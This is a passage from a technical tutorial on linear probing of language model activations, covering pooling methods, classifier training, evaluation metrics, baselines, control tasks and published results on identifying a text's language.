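The highest activation does badly in the opposite situation, where every token carries a weak signal. Language is much closer to this situation. In the earlier example, with a difference of 0.2 standard deviations and 512 independent tokens, the average had an error of 1.2%. The highest activation has an error of about 38% even at the best threshold, because it discards the evidence from every other token.

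### Other ways to pool

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six pooling methods in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. In the table, $s_t = w \cdot h_t$ is the score of token $t$ without the constant $b$. The last two columns show each method's result for two four-token texts with the same average score.

| Method | Formula | Scores 1, 1, 1, 1 | Scores 0, 0, 4, 0 |
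|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | 1 | 1 |
| Last token | $s_T$ | 1 | 0 |
| Max | $\max_t s_t$ | 1 | 4 |
| Max of rolling means, window of $m$ tokens | $\max_i \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} s_{i+j}$ | 1 | 2 (for $m = 2$) |
| Softmax, temperature $\phi$ | $\sum_t p_t s_t$, with $p_t = e^{s_t/\phi} / \sum_u e^{s_u/\phi}$ | 1 | 1.7 (for $\phi = 5$) |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t)$, with $a_t = e^{q \cdot h_t} / \sum_u e^{q \cdot h_u}$ | 1 (if $v \cdot h_t = s_t$) | Depends on $q$ |

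Softmax pooling takes a weighted average of the token scores, with more weight on higher-scoring tokens. A very high temperature makes the weights equal, which gives the mean, and a temperature near zero puts all the weight on the top token, which gives the maximum. Attention pooling uses one vector, $q$, to set each token's weight and another, $v$, to set its score, so a token can have a large influence without having a high score.

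These weights change during training, so softmax and attention probes need the activations of every token. For the Europarl data, that means 470 GB per layer instead of 0.9 GB.

"Max pooling" can mean two things. McKenzie and colleagues score every token with the probe and keep the highest score. Ennadir and colleagues take the highest value in each dimension and apply the probe to the resulting vector. Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe's weights are both 1. The highest token score is 3, but the vector of highest values is (3, 3), which scores 6 even though no token had both activations. For a single neuron with a positive weight, the two methods give the same score.

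Ennadir and colleagues also tested the sum. When all texts have the same number of tokens, the sum is the mean multiplied by a constant, so it gives a linear probe no additional information. When lengths differ, the sum is larger for longer texts, so a probe can rely on length, which would be a serious problem when probing for dataset source.

### Evidence on which method works best

Ennadir and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of frozen language models, for tasks that depend on the whole text and for predicting the next token. The table gives accuracies in percent for Qwen2.5-14B. Banking is a text classification task.

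| Pooling | Banking | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85.4 | 53.9 |
| Sum | 82.7 | 47.1 |
| Max | 77.8 | 25.6 |
| Last token | 34.5 | 91.0 |
| Weighted mean, one learned weight per position | 86.9 | 90.7 |
| Attention | 66.4 | 40.6 |

The mean works better than the last token for text classification, and the reverse is true for next-token prediction. This makes sense because the model predicts the next token from its last vector, while the evidence for a text's category can be anywhere. The weights learned for each position in Mistral-7B are consistent with this explanation. They were concentrated on the final token for next-token prediction, but almost equal for text classification. Learned weighting was therefore close to plain averaging on the kind of task that most resembles language identification.

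The last token's disadvantage varies a lot, however. On Banking it was 60 points in a smaller Qwen 2.5 model but only 8 points in BERT, where every token's vector can reflect the whole text. Every method used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data, so some of the gap may come from poorly suited training settings rather than missing information. On a task of matching passages to their endings, the mean led by 5 points in Mistral-7B when inputs were at most 16 tokens long. At 64 tokens the two were level, and at 128 the last token was a point ahead.

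McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, by similar amounts, and using only the last token did consistently poorly. Of the top three, mean pooling did best when there was little training data, probably because it has the least to learn. Max pooling came close to the best methods on one set of medical dialogues, where they suspect that a few specific words indicate the label. Karvonen and colleagues also found in SAEBench that mean pooling slightly beat max pooling.

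Two studies from 2026 are more favourable to the last token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared it with mean and max pooling in three models, for two properties: whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. The last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. But six of those eight wins were over max pooling, which the test disadvantaged by applying a direction fitted at the last token to all the other tokens.

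The difference between the mean and the last token is smaller. It was measured in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For truthfulness, the mean scored 0.007 to 0.016 lower than the last token, a significant difference in two of the three models. For sentiment, it scored 0.006 to 0.015 higher, but the difference wasn't significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because sentiment runs through the whole review. Whether an answer is true, however, may depend on its final word. Language runs through a text even more consistently than sentiment does.

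Hazenoot and colleagues found no single best pooling method for their company-report sentences. For each of the twelve combinations of model and topic, they selected the method with the highest validation accuracy. They chose max pooling six times, the last token five times and the mean once, though when the mean tied with another method, they chose the other method.

Unlike Europarl speeches, their inputs were prompts that defined the topic, included a sentence, and asked whether the sentence was about that topic, often ending with words such as "Final answer:". At the last token, the model is about to answer the question, so it makes sense that the answer is easy to extract there. Nothing in a bare speech that stops after 512 tokens requires the model to summarize its language at that point. Last-token probes were also more sensitive to the prompt's wording. Across seven wordings, their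 accuracy varied by 3 to 5 points, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 points for mean-pooled probes.

### When the signal is a small part of a long text

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found a severe failure of averaging in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on long prompts in which the request came before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts, built similarly, had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens.

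| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |

Dilution explains the first row. A request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about 1/9,000 of the average. Attention pooling could in principle ignore the code, but its weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of tokens with small weights can together outweigh the few that matter.

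The maximum of a moving average tends to be higher for longer texts, because more tokens give more chances for a high score. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is almost 5. A threshold that suits short texts therefore causes false alarms on long ones.

The method in the third row computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. This avoids most of the dilution but still requires several neighbouring tokens to score highly. Both attention probes first pass the activations through a small neural network, so they are not linear. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, missing only 1.3% of the attacks, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

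These results would matter for a probe meant to find a French quotation in a long English report, or a few lines of SQL in a Python project, but they matter little for a 512-token speech that is entirely in French.

### Positions to leave out

Not every position belongs in the average. Models usually process texts in batches, and software fills up the shorter texts with padding tokens so that all of them have the same length. Suppose a text has 100 real tokens and 412 padding tokens. If the average includes all 512, the text's own signal shrinks to about a fifth, and the probe can use the amount of padding to infer the text's length. Ennadir and colleagues excluded padding from pooling. The usual way to do this is to give each position a value $m_t$ of 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding, and compute

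$$\bar{h} = \frac{\sum_t m_t h_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

With last-token pooling, the researcher has to make sure to take the last real token and not the last padding token.

In many transformers, the residual stream contains extremely large values at the first position, almost regardless of which token is there. If the first vector is 500 times as large as a typical one, it has about as much weight in a 512-token average as all the other tokens combined, yet it contains no information about the rest of the text. Dropping it loses almost no information, and the same is true of special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a text, and of any prompt shared by all the texts. Sadeghi and Becker left out special tokens and, when probing for truthfulness, averaged over only the answer, not the question.

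Boilerplate is the hardest to exclude because its position varies. Skipping the first 50 tokens, as Gurnee and colleagues did, leaves in the rest of any longer licence notice and any boilerplate further down. Attention can also carry information from a notice into the vectors of later tokens, so the notice can still affect the average after its own positions are excluded. Deleting the notice from the text before running the model removes both its own vectors and its effect on later ones.

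### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on where in the text the evidence is. If most tokens carry some of it, as with natural language, programming language and most dataset sources, the mean is the best default, especially when labelled texts are scarce. If the evidence may be confined to a short passage, the maximum of rolling means is better, with a threshold set on texts about as long as those the probe will be used on. The last token suits properties that only become clear at the end, and texts inside a prompt that asks about the property. Attention pooling is worth trying when there are plenty of labelled texts and enough storage for every token's activations. If several methods seem reasonable, the validation set can be used to choose between them, just as it is used to choose a layer.

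Probes for is_french use each neuron's average activation over all the tokens of a speech except the first. In Pythia 1B, this gives each labeled speech one vector of 8,192 averages at each of the 16 layers.

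## Training the classifier and judging its score

With one pooled vector per speech at each layer, training a probe is an ordinary classification problem. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the language model once on every text and save the pooled vector at each layer.
2. Standardise the vectors, using means and standard deviations from the training texts only.
3. At each layer, fit a regularised logistic regression to the training texts, at several strengths of regularisation.
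4. Choose the layer and strength with the best score on the validation texts.
5. Score that one probe on the test texts.

Only the first step needs the language model, so trying more settings later costs little.

### Fitting the probe

Standardising a neuron means subtracting its mean activation and dividing by its standard deviation. This matters because regularisation penalises large weights. A neuron with activations around 0.01 needs a weight a hundred times as large as a neuron with activations around 1 to have the same effect on the score. Without standardisation, the penalty would tend to reduce the influence of the neuron with smaller activations.

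Training then looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if text $i$ is French and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the probe's probability that it is French, and $c_i$ is the weight given to its class. The first part is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. The second is the penalty, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps the weights smaller.

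Gurnee and colleagues used balanced class weights, which give the two classes equal total weight. Because 11% of the texts are French, each French text counts about eight times as much as each non-French text. The probe then labels a text French when the true probability exceeds about 11%, rather than 50%, so it misses fewer French texts but mislabels more of the others as French.

For nine languages, the researcher can train nine separate yes-or-no probes, as Gurnee and colleagues did, or one softmax classifier. A softmax classifier computes a score $s_k$ for each language and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

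$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Softmax suits texts that have exactly one label. Its weights are harder to interpret, because adding the same vector to the weights of all nine languages doesn't change any of the probabilities. A separate probe for French is therefore more convenient for finding French neurons.

Researchers tune probes in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues tuned their settings on a few combinations of model and feature, then used the best ones for every combination. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried ten settings of each probing method on each of 113 datasets and kept the one with the best validation score.

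### Choosing on the test set inflates the score

Choosing a layer by its test accuracy can inflate the reported score. If a model has 32 layers and the probe at every layer has a true accuracy of 95%, each accuracy measured on 1,000 test texts has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 scores would typically be about 96.4%, or about 99% with only 100 test texts. Real layers tend to make mistakes on the same texts, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it grows with each additional setting the researcher tries on the test set.

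The same bias can make one method look better than another. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a researcher who trains many versions of a new method and keeps the one with the best test score could wrongly conclude that it beats the baselines. They therefore choose among methods by validation score too. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose the layer and $\alpha$ using artificially corrupted sentences, then tested the probe on separate benchmarks of human grammaticality judgements. This guards against settings that scored well by chance and against a probe that only detects quirks of its training data.

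### Overfitting

One layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 neurons, but the dataset-source collection has only 8,413 sequences. A dense probe fits every label if it solves

$$w \cdot x_i + b = \pm 1$$

for every sequence, with the sign given by the label. That is 8,413 equations in 16,385 unknowns. If the vectors are in general position, which roughly means that none is an exact combination of the others, a solution exists for any labels at all, including coin flips. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the activations contain the label.

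A linear classifier can still separate randomly labelled texts when there are more texts than neurons. For points in general position, almost every random labelling is separable until the number of points approaches twice the number of weights, or 32,770 points here. The full Europarl set has fewer than that, with 28,084 sequences.

On new texts, though, a probe trained on coin-flip labels is right only half the time. Overfitting can't produce a good score on a properly separated test set, but it can hide a real signal, because weights that fit noise in the training texts cause errors on new ones. A stronger regularization penalty or fewer inputs to the probe can help. Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest difference in mean activation between the classes, which is about 6% of the neurons in a layer of the largest model. This selection has to use only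 the training texts, because otherwise the test labels would influence which neurons the probe uses.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Take a test set of 1,000 texts, of which 110 are French, and a probe with these results:

| | Probe answers "French" | Probe answers "not French" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French texts | 105 | 5 | 110 |
| Other texts | 40 | 850 | 890 |

The probe is right on 955 texts, an accuracy of 0.955. That sounds excellent, but a classifier that always answers "not French" has an accuracy of 0.89. Precision is the share of "French" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of French texts that the probe finds:

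$$\text{precision} = \frac{105}{105+40} = 0.72 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{105}{105+5} = 0.95$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.82$$

The accuracy doesn't show that more than a quarter of the texts the probe labels French are in another language. A classifier that always answers "not French" finds no French texts, so its F1 is 0 by the usual convention. One that always answers "French" has an F1 of 0.20, so 0.20 is a better baseline than 0.

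Precision also depends on how common French is. The probe wrongly accepts 4.5% of non-French texts. If half the texts were French, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.96, but in a web collection that is 1% French, they would give only 0.18. F1 scores from datasets with different shares of positives are therefore not comparable. AUROC doesn't depend on this share or on the threshold, and Wang and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both use it. But AUROC can be high even when the threshold is badly placed, so it makes sense to report F1 as well.

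Precision and recall can also indicate how broad a feature is, especially for a probe that uses a single neuron. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower. Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns in Pythia 6.9B. One neuron with high recall for passive verbs also fired on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another had high precision but low recall for verbs in general, because it fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

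Before drawing such conclusions for French, the researcher should check which texts the probe gets wrong. If 36 of the 40 false alarms are Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, the probe may be detecting Romance languages in general. Five false alarms from each of the eight other languages would instead point to a loose threshold or a noisy signal. Balanced class weights alone push the probe towards high recall and low precision, so the researcher should also check whether the pattern persists at other thresholds.

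### Baselines

A probe's score needs comparisons, and each baseline removes a different explanation for a good score.

| Baseline | What the probe's lead over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Always predict the most common class | The score comes only from class imbalance |
| Same procedure with shuffled labels | The score comes from chance or from a mistake such as using test labels in training |
| Bag of words, trained on the same texts | Word counts alone are enough |
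| Probe on the embedding layer | The token vectors already contain the label in a form that a linear probe can use |
| Probe on a randomly initialised model | The architecture produces the result without any training |
| External language identifier | The task is so hard that even a weak probe would look good beside other methods |

A researcher who tests a probe against shuffled labels has to repeat the whole procedure for each shuffle, including the choice of layer. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to test whether Pythia models had seen particular texts in training. In its simulations, a test that kept the fitted probe fixed raised false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a test that refitted the probe for each shuffle.

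*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averaged its control scores over ten shuffles, which is enough for a rough baseline but too few for a significance test. Even if the real probe beats all ten, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 shuffles. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) also scales each result by the spread of its control scores, because its two controls differed more in spread than in mean.

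Researchers should make a bag-of-words baseline as strong as they can, because a weak one makes any probe look impressive. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) classified questions by the kind of thinking they require. Its probes on a model's residual stream reached about 90% accuracy. Logistic regression did substantially worse, both on weighted word counts and on ready-made sentence vectors, so simple features of the wording didn't fully explain the probes' success. The gap between probe and baseline is likely to be tiny when the property being classified is language.

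The embedding baseline depends on how the token vectors are pooled. With mean pooling, it is another bag-of-tokens classifier. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, used the last token's vector instead, and their probes' scores for five languages rose by an average of 76 points between the embeddings and the first layer. Most of this increase probably comes from the first layer's attention, which can bring in information from the other words. At the embedding layer, the last token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, and many sentences in all five languages end in the same punctuation mark. Kim and Lee suggest instead that separating languages is inherent to the architecture.

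In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) pooled over all tokens of short stories to predict labels such as topic and style. In their two largest models, accuracy was about 30% lower near the first layers than at its peak. They concluded that the models had learned to detect these features internally. This difference in accuracy is more informative than Kim and Lee's jump, because the early-layer probes had access to every token.

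Even a score that rises with depth needs a control. Braun trained placebo probes that could use only surface differences between texts. Their accuracy varied by up to 29 points from layer to layer when the two sets of texts came from different periods. The variation was larger when the texts differed more on the surface, with a correlation of 0.87 over six comparisons. When the label is dataset source, a score that peaks in the middle layers could therefore partly reflect how well those layers preserve formatting or vocabulary.

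A baseline's score is also uncertain, because it varies between random splits. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of one of Braun's results from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

A randomly initialised model is a strong baseline. A probe can often identify French from averages of random token vectors, because those averages still depend on how often each token occurs. A stricter baseline keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. On this version of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe identified words' parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on the trained model's two layers.

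An external language identifier, such as FastText, also helps find bad labels. If the identifier and the probe both classify a text labeled French as English, the label is probably wrong.

### Control tasks and selectivity

That ELMo result comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which examines how much of a probe's success comes from its own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang built a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. For example, "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

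| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on word identity.

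Control tasks need a different design when the label belongs to a whole text. In a word-level control task, a word such as "cat" keeps the same random tag in the training and test sets, so a probe can memorise the tag and predict it at test time. But a speech occurs only once, so if every speech gets a random label, even a powerful probe can only predict the test labels at chance. Selectivity then measures only how far the probe's accuracy on the real task exceeds chance. This is easy to overlook when a description doesn't mention that each word keeps the same label, as in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which defines a control task as random labels on inputs.

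A control can attach random labels to something that recurs across texts and that the probe might exploit, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so the paper used two controls for position. The first gave each position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat the second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

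For dataset source, the year of a text could replace position. Giving each year a random label would show how easily the probe can recover dates. Shuffling the source labels among texts from the same year would show how well dates alone predict the source. For Europarl, speakers would work in the same way, provided each speaker appears in both the training and test sets.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity that success on random labels comes only from the probe. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes any labelling of those words easier to learn. The paper's prompt-based probe learned random part-of-speech tags with 74% accuracy, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite.

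### Should a probe be simple or accurate?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the label $T$ and the representation $R$, meaning how much knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

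$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing $R$, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty after. $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy, its average penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy, so it gives a tighter lower bound on the information $R$ carries about the label. On this view, the researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex.

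For a label that is true of 11% of texts, $H(T)$ is 0.50 bits. If a probe's cross-entropy on new texts is 0.10 bits, the activations contain at least 0.40 bits about whether a text is French. (A probe trained with balanced class weights first needs its probabilities corrected, because it overestimates the chance of French.)

Activations can't contain more information about the label than the text does, and Pimentel and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption, a model's full set of token vectors contains exactly as much. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language and nothing about the model. They propose measuring the information gained over a simpler representation instead. In part-of-speech tagging, the estimated gain of multilingual BERT over fastText word vectors, which ignore context, was positive in only five of eleven languages and negative in the other six. The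 true gain can't be negative, so even their carefully tuned probes were imperfect.

They also object to control tasks because the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. But they concede that simple probes may reveal how easy the information is to extract, and they call for a precise definition of this ease of extraction.

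Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the online version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next one, and retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until all the labels are sent. A label takes few bits if the probe assigns it a high probability, so the total is low if the probe learns quickly.

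Here is an invented example with 1,000 texts and two layers. The probes at both layers eventually become equally accurate.

| Labels sent | Cost per label, layer A | Cost per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Next 400 | 0.3 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Last 500 | 0.1 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Total | 270 bits | 400 bits |

A code based only on the fact that 11% of texts are French would need about 500 bits. Both layers allow a shorter code, but the label is easier to learn from layer A. Accuracy for language is often close to 100% at many layers, so code length can reveal differences between layers that accuracy doesn't show.

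Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated trained from randomised models more clearly. On the first layer, with another part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the randomised one, while description length was 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the randomised one.

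More recent work mostly accepts that the activations contain no information beyond what is in the input, and studies how they organise it. *Before the Choice* (2026) treats baselines that reconstruct the property from the input as part of defining the claim, not as extra numbers to report. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on the information bound alone. Its probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions had a selectivity above 25 points in all five models, but the estimated information was zero in three of them. The probes often chose the right answer, but were so overconfident when wrong that their cross-entropy was worse than that of guessing from the answer frequencies.

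Training both a linear probe and one with a hidden layer often shows which to use. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the two gave the same overall pattern of results. For language, Kim and Lee found average differences of at most half a point in five of their six models, and 4.5 points in the sixth, GPT-OSS-20B. When the scores are close, the linear probe is the better choice because its weights are easier to inspect and there is less doubt about which computation the probe itself is doing.

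### What the scores allow one to conclude

The table applies only if the test set is properly separated from the training set and the differences are larger than the variation between random splits. None of the patterns shows that the model uses the label, because testing that requires an experiment that changes the activations.

| Pattern of scores | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Perfect on training texts, chance on test texts | The probe has overfitted, and the label may or may not be decodable |
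| No better than shuffled labels, even with good regularisation | This probe can't find the label at this layer with this pooling and this many texts, but it could be present in another form |
| Far above shuffled labels, level with bag of words | The label is decodable, but word counts are enough to explain it |
| Above the embedding layer, level with a randomised model | The architecture mixes token information in a helpful way, without any need for training |
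| Above bag of words, the embedding layer and a randomised model | Training has made the label easier to extract than it is from any of these |
| Linear probe poor, nonlinear probe good | The information is present, but the probe may be doing much of the computation |
| Equal accuracy at two layers, shorter description length at one | The label is easier to learn from that layer |
| One neuron with high recall and low precision | The neuron may respond to a broader feature or several features, or the threshold may be too low |
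| One neuron with high precision and low recall | The neuron may respond to a narrower feature, or the threshold may be too high |
| Good on one corpus, poor on another | The probe depends partly on features of the first corpus |

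## What probes for language have shown

A linear probe can identify a text's language from most layers of most multilingual models, often with more than 90% accuracy. It is less clear what this accuracy reveals about the model, so several studies have tried removing the language information to see what changes.

### Multilingual BERT and centring

For their 2020 paper on multilingual BERT, Libovický and colleagues collected 110,000 Wikipedia sentences per language and set aside 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The 96.0% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from the best layer and is a strong result for single sentences in 73 languages, where random guessing would be right 1.4% of the time.

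They then tried to remove the language information by centring, which subtracts from each sentence's vector the average vector $\mu_\ell$ of its language:

$$\tilde{h} = \bar{h} - \mu_\ell$$

Suppose French sentence vectors average (3, 1) and English ones (0, 1). A French sentence at (3.2, 2.0) and its English translation at (0.1, 2.1) are 3.1 apart. Centring subtracts each language's average, which moves them to (0.2, 1.0) and (0.1, 1.1), 0.14 apart. The proposed explanation is that a language's average mostly reflects what its sentences have in common, such as function words like "the" and "of", while differences in meaning cancel out.

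To test whether centring preserves meaning, they took 3,000 sentences in six languages and picked the most similar vector in the other language as each sentence's translation.

| Vectors | Language identified | Translation found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | 96.0% | 77.6% |
| Centred averages | 85.3% | 83.8% |
| Averages mapped into the "English space" | not tested | 98.3% |

The last row uses a linear map fitted to a small set of translated sentences. When a program grouped the language averages by similarity, the groups matched the language families with a score of 82 out of 100, compared with 62 for random grouping.

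Centring requires knowing the language of every sentence in advance, including the test sentences, so the authors call it an oracle experiment. In principle it could make classification easier, because it changes each vector in a way that depends on the correct language. They argue that since accuracy fell, centring must have removed information about language.

The same problem affects their comparison with static word vectors, which ignore context. These come in a separate table for each language, aligned so that words with the same meaning have similar vectors. Averages of these vectors identified 44 languages with 99.5% accuracy, which fell to 2.3% after centring. But looking up "son" requires knowing whether it is the English word or the French word for "his", so the choice of vector already depends on the language being predicted. The 99.5% is therefore not comparable with BERT's 96.0%.

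The 2.3% is exactly what guessing among 44 languages would give, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Take a softmax classifier that ignores its input and predicts each language $k$ with a probability equal to its share of the texts, $\pi_k$. The gradient of its loss with respect to that language's weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \pi_k\,(\mu - \mu_k)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all texts and $\mu_k$ is the average of texts in language $k$. After exact centring, all these averages are equal and the gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex, no other weights can do better, so the trained classifier can only guess.

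BERT's 85.3% after centring is therefore puzzling. The subtracted averages may not have matched the vectors that the classifier received, for example because the averages came from a different sample of sentences.

In the 2019 preprint by Libovický and colleagues, centring lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 28.5%, which is much closer to what the mathematics predicts than the 85.3% in the other version. Neither paper explains the difference. The scores for finding translations are identical in both versions, so the change probably came from how they trained or tested the language classifier, not from the averages themselves. Neither figure is a reliable measure of how much language information survives centring.

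The revision also changed the results of a second experiment. The authors continued training BERT while extra classifiers tried to identify the language, and adjusted BERT to make those classifiers fail. In the 2020 paper, this lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 79.6% on the vector of [cls], a special token at the start of the input, but only from 96.0% to 95.1% on the average. They saw this as support for the idea that function words and sentence structure reveal the language. In the preprint, accuracy on the average had dropped to 23.0%, and they had concluded that the attempt to remove language information worked.

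### Newer models, layer by layer

*Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) compares LaBSE, a sentence encoder trained to give translations similar vectors, with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary language model of similar size. The table shows F1 scores in percent for mean-pooled vectors on FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences in about 200 languages. The nearest-neighbour classifier assigns each sentence the most common language among its 256 nearest reference sentences.

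| Layer | LaBSE, linear | LaBSE, neighbours | Qwen2.5, linear | Qwen2.5, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.1 | 88.4 | 94.2 | 83.7 |
| Middle | 94.2 | 78.9 | 91.8 | 55.3 |
| Last | 70.9 | 3.9 | 92.5 | 71.7 |

In Qwen2.5, the representations of translations were most similar in the middle layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.59 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last. The nearest-neighbour score was also lowest in the middle layer, but the linear probe's performance barely dropped there.

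A distance-based classifier and a linear probe can disagree because distance depends on every dimension, while the probe can give no weight to dimensions that don't help. Suppose two languages differ by 4 standard deviations along one dimension, and 99 other dimensions vary only with meaning. A probe that uses the first dimension misclassifies about 2% of sentences. But the other 99 dominate the distances, so about a third of the time, a random English sentence is closer to a given French sentence than another random French sentence is. A linear probe can therefore identify language accurately even in a layer that groups sentences mostly by meaning.

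Pooling also makes a large difference to how well a linear probe can identify language from LaBSE's last layer. The probe scored 70.9% on the average of the token vectors but only 30.0% on the [CLS] vector, which LaBSE is trained to make similar across translations. Training one vector this way can leave plenty of language information in the others.

Kim and Lee covered more models, with 268 layers in total, but only five languages: English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. They trained on 5,000 sentences per language and used the last token's vector, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores for averaged token vectors. They report a mean accuracy of 99.8% in their introduction, but the averages over layers in their table range from 85.5% for GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. If those averages include the embedding layer, where accuracy is close to the 20% expected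 from guessing, that may explain a few percentage points of the gap.

It can't explain the result for Chinese in GPT-OSS-20B, which averaged 71.6% and fell to 59.2% at the last layer. Chinese should be the easiest of the five, since it is the only one with its own script. The low score probably reflects using a single token's vector, or training the probe for at most three passes over the data, more than a lack of language information in the layer.

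*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) trained logistic regression on sentence vectors for about 200 languages. The F1 score, averaged over languages, was 0.91 at the first layer and did not fall below about 0.88 at any layer. The paper concludes that language-specific information is present throughout the model.

Han and colleagues found the same in two encoders that place images and captions in a shared space. They trained a probe to distinguish 13 languages on translated captions from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on XM3600, a separate multilingual caption set. On the encoders' final output, the probe identified the language with 99.8% accuracy in MetaCLIP-2 and 99.7% in SigLIP-2.

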